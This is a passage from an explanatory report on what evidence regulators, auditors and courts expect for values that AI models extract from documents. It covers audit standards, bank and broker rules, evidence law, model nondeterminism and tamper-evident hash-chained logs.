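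The judgment also limits a company's ability to withhold information as a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. MLex adds that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used.

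This could be enough for the rejected applicant to find the error. If the lender discloses that it used a monthly income of 1,240.00, the applicant can check the payslip and see 2,140.00. The applicant knows the document, so the lender doesn't need to draw a box around the number. Disclosing the income figure is less useful when the lender calculated it as an average from six payslips and two bank statements, because the applicant then needs to know which values went into it.

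If a person makes the decision with real discretion, the applicant may not be entitled to an explanation of the logic. Article 15 still entitles the applicant to a copy of their personal data, including the stored salary, and Article 16 entitles them to have inaccurate data corrected.

### Duties of public bodies

Public bodies often have to explain their decisions whether or not they use AI. In Germany, section 35 of Book X of the Social Code requires a benefits office's written decisions to include the main facts and legal grounds behind them. A rejection letter that gives the applicant's income as 1,240.00 would reveal the misreading even if it didn't mention the software.

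Section 35 does not require reasons for decisions issued with automatic equipment if the circumstances do not call for them. The recipient can still demand written reasons within a year, which is twice the minimum period for keeping AI Act logs. Section 25 lets applicants inspect the parts of the file they need to defend their legal interests. An office that deletes its logs after six months could therefore still have to justify the decision, and would need the payslip and the extracted income in the file to do so.

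The US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the state ends their payments. The decision-maker must state the reasons and "indicate the evidence he relied on", but need not write a full legal opinion. Naming a document, such as a March payslip, would probably meet this requirement, even without citing the specific passage.

The Federal Records Act requires US federal agencies to keep "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions and essential transactions. One purpose is to protect the legal and financial rights of people directly affected by an agency's actions. The Act covers the Department of Veterans Affairs, and ending a supplier's contract is the kind of transaction it concerns. But it does not specifically require agencies to record where software found a contract's value or each correction staff made to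 that value.

### No general duty to record a source location

Articles 12, 19, 26 and 86 of the AI Act do not require anyone to store the page, passage or bounding box that an extracted value came from, and the 2026 amendments did not add such a duty. There is also no such requirement in Articles 5, 15 and 22 of the GDPR, the two sections of the German Social Code, *Goldberg v. Kelly* or the Federal Records Act's general duty to document decisions. Rules for particular sectors or countries may be stricter.

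A duty to record source locations could still arise indirectly. Article 12 of the AI Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a technical standard or court could decide that some uses need source locations. Under the GDPR, a regulator could conclude that an organisation cannot demonstrate accuracy without them. That argument is weak for a one-page payslip, where the applicant can easily find the number, but much stronger for a disability claim that depends on one date in a 200-page medical file, because neither the applicant nor the benefits office can readily check the date without a page number.

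## What evidence do auditors, financial supervisors and courts ask for?

The wholesaler's invoice tool falls outside the AI Act's logging duties, but an auditor may test the totals it extracts because they end up in the company's accounts. A lender's supervisor may take an interest in the payslip reader, and either company may have to prove an extracted figure in court. Auditors, supervisors and judges checked figures long before models read documents, and most of their rules apply to extracted values without mentioning AI.

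### How an auditor tests a figure in the accounts

Auditors of companies listed in the US follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires auditors to support their opinion with "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence, which must be greater for riskier items, and "appropriate" means that the evidence is relevant and reliable.

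Under the standard, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. This limits what a company can prove by rerunning its extraction model. If three runs all return 1,284.00 for the invoice total, they may all contain the same misreading. It is better for the auditor to check the invoice itself, because evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.

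Original documents are also more reliable than scans, whose reliability depends on the company's controls over scanning. Those controls matter because scanning can introduce errors, as it did when Xerox machines swapped digits.

The ledger entry "total due = 1,284.00" is information that the company produced. An auditor who relies on such information can test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. To test accuracy, the auditor might pick 60 entries and compare each with its invoice. To test the controls, the auditor might check who can change the prompt, the schema or the model, and whether doubtful values go to a clerk. A control test from March is weak evidence about October if the vendor replaced the model in July, so the auditor would also need a record of model versions.

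The supplier's PDF came from outside the company, so it falls under .10A, a new paragraph of AS 1105 on external information that a company gives its auditor in electronic form. The PCAOB (2025) applies the paragraph to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so it first affects most companies' 2026 accounts. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor then tests whether the company modified it, or tests the controls that should prevent or track such changes.

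The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) applies the paragraph to invoices and customer payments. In one example, vendors send PDF invoices, which the company stores exactly as received. Each invoice is a small part of a low-risk expense account, and the auditor matches selected expenses to the PDFs without having to test separately whether the company altered them. In another example, a company receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank and converts it to its accounting system's format. Because the company processed the data, the auditor has to compare a selection with the bank statements or test the controls over the conversion.

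Neither example involves AI extraction, but a company that hands its auditor the original PDFs is close to the first case. A company that hands over only a table of values that a model extracted from the PDFs is closer to the second, and the auditor has good reason to ask for the PDFs as well.

PCAOB rules allow an auditor to test every item, a sample, or specific items such as large or suspicious amounts, but the auditor can't project the results from specific items to the rest. Many companies have clerks review only the values that the software marks as uncertain, so the error rate among those values can't be used to estimate the error rate among the unreviewed ones. A random sample allows such an estimate, though a small sample gives only a rough one. If 5 percent of all values were wrong, a random sample of 60 would still contain no errors about one time in 20.

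### Working papers for an outsider

Auditors must also document the audit itself. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to see who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

If it later looks as though the auditor skipped a procedure, a spoken explanation can clarify the written evidence but can't replace it. The standard does not require a page number or a bounding box for each figure, but the auditor has to identify the items inspected. Invoice numbers may be enough for this. For a systematic sample, it is enough to record the source, the starting point and the interval, such as every 40th invoice from number 452 onwards. For significant contracts, the file should include copies or abstracts.

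The auditor must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing the audit report and keep it for seven years. During that time nobody may delete anything from it, and any addition must carry a date, a name and a reason. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set the seven-year period, as the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* explains.

These duties fall on the auditor, not on the company that extracted the values, but an auditor can only document evidence that the company still has. The same outsider test would suit the company's own evidence records. To pass, they would have to let an accountant who had never seen the extraction pipeline work out where the value 1,284.00 came from and who changed it.

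### The company's own duties under Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual and quarterly reports and their own responsibility for its internal controls. Under section 404, management must assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and at many larger companies the outside auditor also gives an opinion on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires the company to keep evidence that reasonably supports management's assessment.

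A 1977 law requires listed companies to keep books and records that reflect their transactions accurately and "in reasonable detail", defined as the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials in managing their own affairs. Such an official might well accept a ledger entry that leads to the right invoice without a box marking the total on the page, but might want a more precise reference for a figure on page 140 of a construction contract.

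Suppose a company's control requires a clerk to check every extracted invoice total above $10,000 before payment. Even if the clerk did so all year, under AS 1105 an auditor cannot conclude that the control works from asking staff alone. The company needs a record of when the clerk opened each invoice and what the clerk changed. Without one, its claim would be as hard to check as the one Veterans Affairs made about its contract reviews.

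### When the auditor uses the model

Auditors have started to use generative models themselves, for instance to read their clients' contracts. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published guidance on this in March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as a framework for gaining appropriate confidence in a tool's output, which leaves the type and amount of checking to professional judgement. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the guidance creates no new auditing standards. It covers risks including deficient output and the misuse of output.

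One of the FRC's examples is a tool that reviews contracts for revenue recognition testing, which checks whether a company counted income in the right period. Suppose the tool reports that a three-year software contract gives the customer no right to cancel. If it has missed a cancellation clause, the company may have recorded income too early. The tool can't cite a passage to show that a clause is absent, so the auditor needs some other check, such as reading a random sample of the contracts in which the tool found no cancellation right.

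Earlier FRC guidance, from June 2025, covers the documentation of AI tools under the existing British standard, ISA (UK) 230. An audit file has to document the AI tools used in the audit, but it need not contain everything the firm recorded about a tool's development and operation. A firm can therefore keep its test results for the contract reader in one place and refer to them, while each client's file records what the tool did in that audit.

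### US bank guidance on models

The payslip reader raises a different issue, because bank supervisors have their own guidance on models. From 2011 the main US text was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), or SR 26-2. It describes good practice in developing, validating and monitoring models, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

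The new guidance is not binding. Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management.

A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A multimodal model that generates the salary on a payslip as text is therefore outside the guidance. An older tool that labels words on the page isn't generative, but it may also be outside, because the guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Copying 2,140.00 from a payslip probably doesn't count as an estimate.

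The credit model that uses the salary is a clearer case. The agencies list input quality among the causes of model risk and include data quality in model testing. Someone validating the credit model could therefore ask how often the salaries are wrong, which could lead them to check the payslip reader. The footnote also leaves banks to use their own risk management to decide on suitable controls for the tools it excludes. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies planned to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones, so this gap may not be permanent.

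SR 11-7 was also guidance, but it was more specific about records. Like the outsider test for audit files, it called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates and what its limitations are. The new text notes more generally that adequate documentation supports managing model risk.

According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old framework. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and an examiners' booklet on model risk. A consultant or vendor who still presents SR 11-7 as a current requirement is citing a withdrawn text. A bank may still require the same documentation from its vendors by contract, and many probably have good reason to.

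### Data lineage under BCBS 239

Supervisors also want large banks to know where their risk figures come from. In 2013, the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, published principles on this, known as BCBS 239. Under these principles, banks should produce accurate risk data, mostly by automated means, and reconcile it with its sources, including accounting records where appropriate. The principles have no legal force of their own, and national supervisors decide how to apply them.

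Data lineage is the record of how data travelled from its source to a report. In its 2024 guide, the European Central Bank expects the banks it supervises to keep complete and current lineage for important risk figures, starting where the bank captures the data and reaching down to individual data attributes. These are supervisory expectations, not law. Banks have been slow to meet even the Basel Committee's older principles. The Committee reported in 2023 that only two of the 31 large banks assessed complied with all of them.

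Suppose a bank uses a model to extract the maturity dates from 8,000 loan agreements, then adds up how much money is due each year. A lineage diagram might trace the totals through four databases back to a field called "maturity_date", which the model filled on 14 March. This covers every step since the dates entered the bank's systems. If the model took a date from an old agreement that the parties had since amended, the total would be wrong even if every later step was correct. The bank can find this error only if the lineage continues into the document itself.

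### Books and records at brokers

US brokers have stricter duties under SEC rules 17a-3 and 17a-4, which are binding. The rules list the records brokers must make and how long they must keep them. Brokers must keep many core records, such as ledgers, for six years and many others, including business communications, for three years.

For decades brokers had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite. Since 2023 they have been able to use an audit trail instead. The trail must record every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible, so that the broker can recreate the original record. If a clerk changed an extracted account number, the trail would keep both numbers. This is close to what someone checking extracted values needs. However, the trail begins with the first stored record, so it may not include the model's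 original output if the broker stores only the final account form.

The SEC rules specify which types of record brokers must keep, regardless of the technology that produced them. Brokers must keep a customer record whether a clerk or a model filled it in, and a model's summary of a meeting probably becomes a business communication once a broker sends it to a client. It is less clear whether brokers must keep prompts, drafts and unused outputs.

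The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, stated in 2024 that its rules are technologically neutral. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA named summarising and extracting information from documents as the most common use of generative AI among its members. It suggested that firms consider logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version they used and when. These suggestions do not make logging every prompt a legal requirement.

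### Proving an extracted value in court

A party that wants to use an item as evidence in a US federal court has to authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that the item is what the party claims. For example, an employee might testify that a PDF is the invoice that arrived from the supplier on 3 March. If someone could have altered or swapped the item, the party may also have to show the chain of custody, meaning who held it from its collection until the trial. Small gaps in the chain usually make the evidence less persuasive rather than inadmissible.

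The document itself is the simplest proof in most disputes about an extracted value. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, Rule 1002 generally requires the original to prove what a document says, and Rule 1003 accepts most duplicates. A database entry such as "total due = 1,284.00" is therefore a poor way to prove what an invoice says when the company can show the court the invoice.

Rule 1006 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows a party to prove the contents of very large sets of documents with a summary or a table, provided that it makes the originals or duplicates available to the other side. In a case involving 5,000 contracts, a party could offer a table of values extracted from them. The rule doesn't require a page number in each row, but without page numbers the other side will find it hard to check the table against the contracts, and may raise this with the judge.

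If the document is lost, or the dispute concerns what the system did, a party can authenticate the output under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate from a qualified person can replace a live witness. A certificate for an extraction pipeline might describe the model, the review step and the error rate in a test on similar documents.

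However, an output can be authentic, meaning that it is exactly what the system returned, and still be wrong. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments to these rules for the federal courts, points out that such a certificate doesn't prevent an opponent from objecting that the information is unreliable.

### The stalled Rule 707

When an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 already requires the methods to be reliable and reliably applied to the facts. But the rule doesn't clearly apply to a witness who "pressed the button" and knows nothing about how the system works. The committee therefore proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold AI output to the same standard when a party offers it without an expert.

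Rule 707 is not in force. After six months of public comments, the committee revised it in May 2026 but did not advance it. The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee's parent body also took no action in June and sent the rule back for further study. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the project.

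Even if the rule took effect, it would probably not cover most extracted values. It would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, and reading a total from an invoice doesn't require an expert. The rule is more likely to cover the output of a model that decides whether 5,000 contracts allow termination after a change of ownership, because that model interprets clauses as well as copying them.

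The revised draft is still useful as a list of what judges might want to know. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and it would require notice to the other side. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules expects judges to consider whether someone validated the process in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators had access to the system, which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The output of many extraction pipelines would be hard to reproduce. If a vendor has retired the model that processed a contract in 2026, nobody can run it again in 2029, and only the stored records can be checked.

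Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend the hearsay rule to AI evidence instead of relying on the expert rules. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes his argument that the exceptions to this rule are well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. One attraction of Bellin's proposal for extraction is that existing hearsay law already admits many routine business records unless the circumstances suggest that they are untrustworthy. A company's invoice data looks more like a routine record than an expert opinion.

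### Checking a document review by sampling

In US civil cases, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests, and these can run into millions of pages. Courts have accepted software that helps to sort them since *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a 2012 decision in New York, so lawyers have more than a decade of experience in defending its output. A party's lawyer must certify that its response to a request rests on a reasonable inquiry. No federal rule prescribes a statistical test, but parties often agree on one and judges sometimes order one.

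The main measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Nobody knows how many relevant documents exist, so reviewers estimate the number by drawing a random sample from the documents the software rejected. The share of relevant documents in that sample is called the elusion rate.

Suppose the software sorts 100,000 documents, keeps 20,000 and rejects 80,000. Lawyers find that 16,000 of the documents it kept are relevant. They then read a random sample of 2,000 rejected documents and find 20 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1 percent. This suggests that the software missed about 800 relevant documents:

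recall = 16,000 / (16,000 + 800) ≈ 95%

Because 20 is a small number, the true elusion rate could plausibly be between 0.6 and 1.5 percent, which puts recall between about 93 and 97 percent. Recall can also be low even when the elusion rate is low. If the lawyers had found only 1,000 relevant documents among those the software kept, the same 800 missed documents would reduce recall to 56 percent.

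A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about chicken prices, set out a test for document review. It called for a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 the software had excluded. An expert on the case then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The order described recall of around 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review, but not as sufficient proof of one.

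A company could test extraction in much the same way. It would draw one random sample from the values the model returned and another from the fields it left blank, and have someone check both against the documents without seeing the model's answers. The blank fields matter because a test of returned values alone would not reveal a missed clause. Recall of 75 percent may be adequate for a reasonable search, but it would be far too low for a payment system.

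### Requirements and retention periods

The audit, broker and court rules in this table are binding, while the two sets of bank texts are guidance or supervisory principles:

| Tradition | What has to be shown | To whom | How long to keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Which evidence the auditor examined, and how it supports the conclusions | An experienced outside auditor, including PCAOB inspectors | Seven years |
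| Company accounts and controls | That the books reflect transactions in reasonable detail and that the controls work | Management, the auditor and the SEC | No single period for all source documents |
| Bank model risk (guidance) | That models perform as expected and that the bank knows their limits | The bank's management and supervisors | None stated in SR 26-2 |
| BCBS 239 (principles) | That risk figures are accurate and agree with their sources | Banking supervisors | No fixed period |
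| Broker records | That required records are complete and the original is recoverable | The SEC and FINRA | Often three or six years |
| Court evidence | That an item is authentic and, where an expert relies on AI, that the method is reliable | The judge, the jury and the other side | No fixed period, but parties must preserve relevant records once they can expect a lawsuit |
| Document review in litigation | That the search for relevant documents was reasonable | The other side and the judge | As for court evidence |

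## What has to be stored for each extracted value?

The rules on audits, evidence and data protection mostly leave organisations to decide what to store about an extracted value. Each item in the evidence record should answer a question that an auditor would ask.

### The record for "total due = 1,284.00"

Suppose the model misread the total on the example invoice as 1,234.00, the sum check failed, and a clerk looked at page 3 and corrected the value before payment. The record would start with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash.

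| Item | Stored for the total due | Question it answers | Lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Hash of the PDF, version 1, received 3 March 2026 | Is this the document the system read? | Someone could swap in a corrected invoice unnoticed |
| Pages sent | 1 to 3 of 3 | Did the model receive everything? | A page the model never saw looks like one it misread |
| Location | Page 3, box (700, 820, 790, 840), scale 0 to 1,000 from top left, marked by the clerk | Where is the value? | The checker has to search three pages |
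| Text | Model: "1,234.00"; clerk: "1,284.00" | What does the page say, and what did the model return? | A misreading looks like a conversion error |
| Normalised value | 1234.00, by amount rule 4 (comma separates thousands) | How did the text become a number? | Nobody can find other amounts that a faulty rule changed |
| Instructions | Invoice schema 12, prompt 31 | What did the system ask for? | It is unclear whether "total due" should include credits |
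| Model | Version of 10 February 2026, temperature 0 | Which software read the page? | Nobody can find other values affected by the same fault |
| Confidence | 0.71, reported by the model; review below 0.90 | Why did a person see this value? | Nobody can test whether the threshold works |
| Validation | Failed: 1,200.00 + 84.00 is not 1,234.00 | Which automatic checks ran? | A skipped check looks like a passed one |
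| Review | Clerk 17 changed 1234.00 to 1284.00 | Who changed the value? | A correction looks like a machine reading |
| Times (4 March) | Extracted 09:14, corrected 09:31, exported 09:32 | In what order did this happen? | The company cannot show that the correction came before the payment |

The printed text and the normalised value need separate entries because a conversion can go wrong even when the model reads the text correctly. For example, "1.284" usually means 1,284 on a German invoice but slightly more than one on an American invoice. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of confidence scores for financial documents, prompts the model to extract each value exactly as printed. Ordinary code can then convert the value, and an auditor can inspect that code.

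The recorded settings should be the ones the software actually sent. One such setting is temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, reports that test logs showed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models although the requests had left the setting out. Some models don't let users choose the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface returns an error if a request sets it for a reasoning model. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, a study of clinical notes, the temperature was fixed at 1.0 for three such models.

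Much of the record is the same for every field on the invoice, so a system can store the file hash, schema, prompt and model details once and refer to them. This only works if the organisation keeps the old versions, because an auditor can't use a reference to prompt 31 if prompt 32 has overwritten it.

### Calculated, scattered and missing values

A lender may use the average of six payslips as an applicant's monthly income. A bounding box can't mark that average, because it isn't on any page. The record should include the six salaries, each with its own source, and the formula, including any rounding. It is safer to have the model extract the salaries and ordinary code calculate the average, because if the model returns only the average, a reviewer can't tell which salaries it used.

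When an invoice total appears in three places, the record should list all three and note whether they agree. Other values depend on several passages. A contract's end date, for example, may depend on a start date on page 2, a three-year term on page 9 and an amendment that extends the term to five years. A list of locations would not show that the amendment overrides page 9, so each location needs a label for its role, such as "repeats the value", "supplies part of it" or "replaced by a later clause".

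If a model reports a field as absent, the auditor needs to know where the system looked. The Veterans Affairs script sent only the start of each contract, so "not found" could only mean "not found in the opening pages". A list of the pages sent would have made this obvious. The prompt in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* has the model omit absent fields, which keeps responses short but makes a field the document lacks look the same as one the model skipped. An explicit null at least shows that the model returned an answer for the field.

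Software can also fill gaps with invented answers. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the program that parsed the models' answers entered a default label whenever it found no valid one, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from real answers. An invoice parser that enters 0.00 for an unreadable tax amount would create the same problem.

### Why a second run can differ

The same model can return different output for the same page, so an auditor cannot reliably replace most of this record by running the invoice through the model again. Khatchadourian uses the term "replay" for a repeated run under a stated configuration, followed by a comparison with the stored records.

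A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most probable token, the output often differs between runs on the same input. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces these differences to rounding.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A hosted model processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The probabilities for an invoice can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

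These tiny differences change the output only when two tokens are almost tied (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1, and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A clearly printed 8 will therefore probably be read as 8 in every run, but a faint 8 that could be a 3 may not be, and an auditor is more likely to ask about the faint one.

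### How often results repeat

Free text varies a lot between identical runs. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24 percent of repeated runs at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9 percent. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a Thinking Machines test in which a much larger model gave 80 different completions in 1,000 identical runs.

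Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical output every time, but GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5 percent of runs. They recommend small models for regulated work, but their evidence doesn't establish that size caused the difference, because they tested only five models and ran them on different systems.

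Extraction seems steadier, at least for simple fields. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) varied the inference settings of older models, and the results differed by at most 0.32 labels per invoice. *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* describes a system that extracts data from medical reports. In three repeated runs, its accuracy stayed at 99.50 percent for the patient's sex and hardly changed for tissue type and T stage (how far the main tumour has grown).

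However, these are averages. If a second run corrects one value and introduces an error in another, accuracy stays the same even though two values have changed. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* compared individual outputs between sessions. Three older models gave consistent background data from medical studies 76 to 91 percent of the time, but consistent outcome data only 45 to 66 percent of the time.

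Fields that require judgement may be even less stable. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini rated the quality of published studies five times, and all five ratings agreed in 62 percent of 1,019 cases. Deciding whether a contract allows termination after a change of ownership is probably closer to this task than to copying an invoice total.

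The number of runs matters when comparing such figures. In Khatchadourian's example, a model returns one label 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. The chance that all k runs agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73 percent for three runs and 43 percent for eight. A vendor who reports "full agreement" after three runs has therefore used an easier test than one who reports it after eight.

An auditor who replays an extraction should compare the value and its location separately, since a second run might return 1,284.00 again but point to the remittance slip instead of the totals row. Khatchadourian recorded 2,957 runs of AI agents on made-up compliance and data-repair cases. In the data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 similarly reached the same decision in every run on 84 percent of cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26 percent.

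### Fixed seeds, repeatable servers and retired models

Some providers let customers set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, and some return a "fingerprint" that identifies the server's configuration. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers information extraction in medicine, reports that neither made results reproducible in the studies it examined.

Whoever runs the server can make results more repeatable by using software whose output does not depend on the batch, but such software is slower. In *CoRun* (2026), it raised the latency of three common operations by a factor of 2.1 to 5.6, so the system described there keeps the faster software and pads each batch to a standard shape instead. *Vosti* (2026) adds that repeatable arithmetic is not enough, because the server's scheduling and cache also affect what the model computes. Customers of a hosted model cannot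 control the server's software, batching, scheduling or cache.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) warns that vendors update hosted models without notice, and concludes that records must capture the model version and configuration so that auditors can explain a different result. If the vendor has withdrawn the model by the time of the audit, the auditor can only run a newer one. The newer model provides a useful second reading of the page, but it can't show why the old model returned the recorded value.

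An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the weights, the numbers that define the model, for as long as it likes. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* recommends this, together with full logs of prompts and settings. Thinking Machines points out that a different processor or software version may still change the result. To reproduce a result, the organisation would therefore have to preserve the whole setup, which may be reasonable for a model used to decide benefit claims but is hard to justify for one used to file invoices.

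### What nobody can regenerate

Normalisation and validation are ordinary code, so anyone with the right version of that code can repeat them. The model's response cannot be repeated this way, so an organisation should store it in full, along with the file as received, the exact request, and any failed attempts and retries. It also has to store the clerk's correction and the times, because software cannot work these out afterwards.

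If the model's response is saved, replay no longer depends on the model. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records from AI agents that develop trading strategies. The replay reran the validation code but reused the decision the model had originally proposed. A language model acting as auditor found all the requested evidence and replayed all 44 runs when the files were arranged by workflow stage and linked to each other. When it received the same files in no particular order, it found 43 percent of the evidence and replayed none of the runs.

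An auditor can replay the invoice record in the same way. Starting from the saved text "1,234.00", they apply amount rule 4, see the sum check fail, and apply the clerk's correction to get 1284.00. If the accounts show a different amount, the record is missing a change to the value.

### How a hash chain exposes later edits

An auditor also has to consider whether someone edited the record itself. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. Here is a chain for the invoice total, with invented and shortened hashes (a real one, under the common SHA-256 method, has 64 characters):

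| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model returned "1,234.00" | None | 5e1c |
| 2 | Clerk 17 changed 1234.00 to 1284.00 | 5e1c | b730 |
| 3 | System exported 1284.00 | b730 | 09fa |

Suppose someone later edits entry 2 to blame clerk 12. When the auditor recomputes entry 2's hash, the result is no longer b730. If the forger replaces b730 with the new hash, entry 3 still contains the old one. To hide the edit, the forger has to rewrite entry 3 and every entry after it.

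An insider with full access to the log could rewrite the chain in seconds. The usual defence is to send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service at regular intervals. Once the service has the hash 09fa, a rewritten chain no longer matches it. AILEX's *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (2026), a proposal for logs of legal AI systems, requires sending the hash daily at its middle level of strictness and hourly at its highest.

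A hash chain can't prove that a value is right, that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that the log is complete. If nobody had corrected the misreading, the chain would have protected 1,234.00 just as well. Someone can also delete the newest entries before the next timestamp, and the shorter chain will still pass every check.

The proposal, edited by Yamakawa, uses counting to look for missing log entries. Every extraction attempt must have exactly one recorded outcome (success, refusal or error), so a log with 500 attempts and 499 outcomes is missing an entry. Yamakawa acknowledges that an insider could still hide a real result by logging a false error, and the proposal suggests comparing the log with separate records such as web server logs.

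Hashing also requires exact formatting rules. The amounts 1284.0 and 1284.00 are equal, but their text has different hashes. Yamakawa therefore recommends storing money as text and putting each entry into a standard form before hashing it.

### PROV, inline XBRL and an expired draft

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published as a standard in 2013, is a general vocabulary for describing where things came from. It distinguishes entities (the PDF and the total in the invoice example), activities (extraction and review) and agents (the clerk and the software). A link called "wasDerivedFrom" connects the total to the PDF. PROV makes records from different systems easier to combine, but it has no standard fields for a bounding box or a confidence score, so each organisation has to add its own.

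Inline XBRL instead puts the data inside the document. Listed companies in the US and the EU use it in their annual reports, which people can read as web pages. A hidden tag around each figure identifies what it measures, the company, the period and the unit, and can also give a scale. If a table in millions shows revenue of "1,284", the tag can specify that the value is 1,284,000,000. The printed text, the normalised value and the conversion rule are then in one place, and software can read the figure without a multimodal model.

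This works only because the company tags its own report. A supplier's ordinary PDF invoice has no such tags. A company can also choose the wrong tag or scale, and the format doesn't record who made that choice.

The AILEX proposal comes closest to an audit log for AI, but it is not a standard. It was a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and accepts drafts from anyone. According to the IETF's page for the draft, it was an individual submission, no part of the organisation had adopted it, and it has expired. A related draft, Kamimura (2026), in *VAP Framework*, dates from July 2026 and is also only a working document.

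The AILEX draft covers legal advice, document drafting and fact-checking, so it has no fields for pages or boxes, but its way of recording human review would also suit extraction. It logs a lawyer's review as a separate entry, marked as an approval, a change or a rejection and linked to the output reviewed. The log flags approvals that take less than 10 seconds, although Yamakawa concedes that reviewers could wait before clicking.

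The text also needs more work because its definitions remove the name of the signature method from an entry before hashing, while its instructions for computing the hash keep it. Two programs that followed different passages would get different hashes for the same entry.

### Linking answers to financial evidence

Two research systems from 2026 attach evidence to AI output in finance. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) splits generated text into separate claims. For instance, a sentence that gives a company's revenue and net income becomes two claims. The first layer stores source material and logs, the second searches them for evidence, and the third checks each claim. For numbers, the third layer compares the value, unit and scale, which would catch 4.2 million reported as 4.2 billion.

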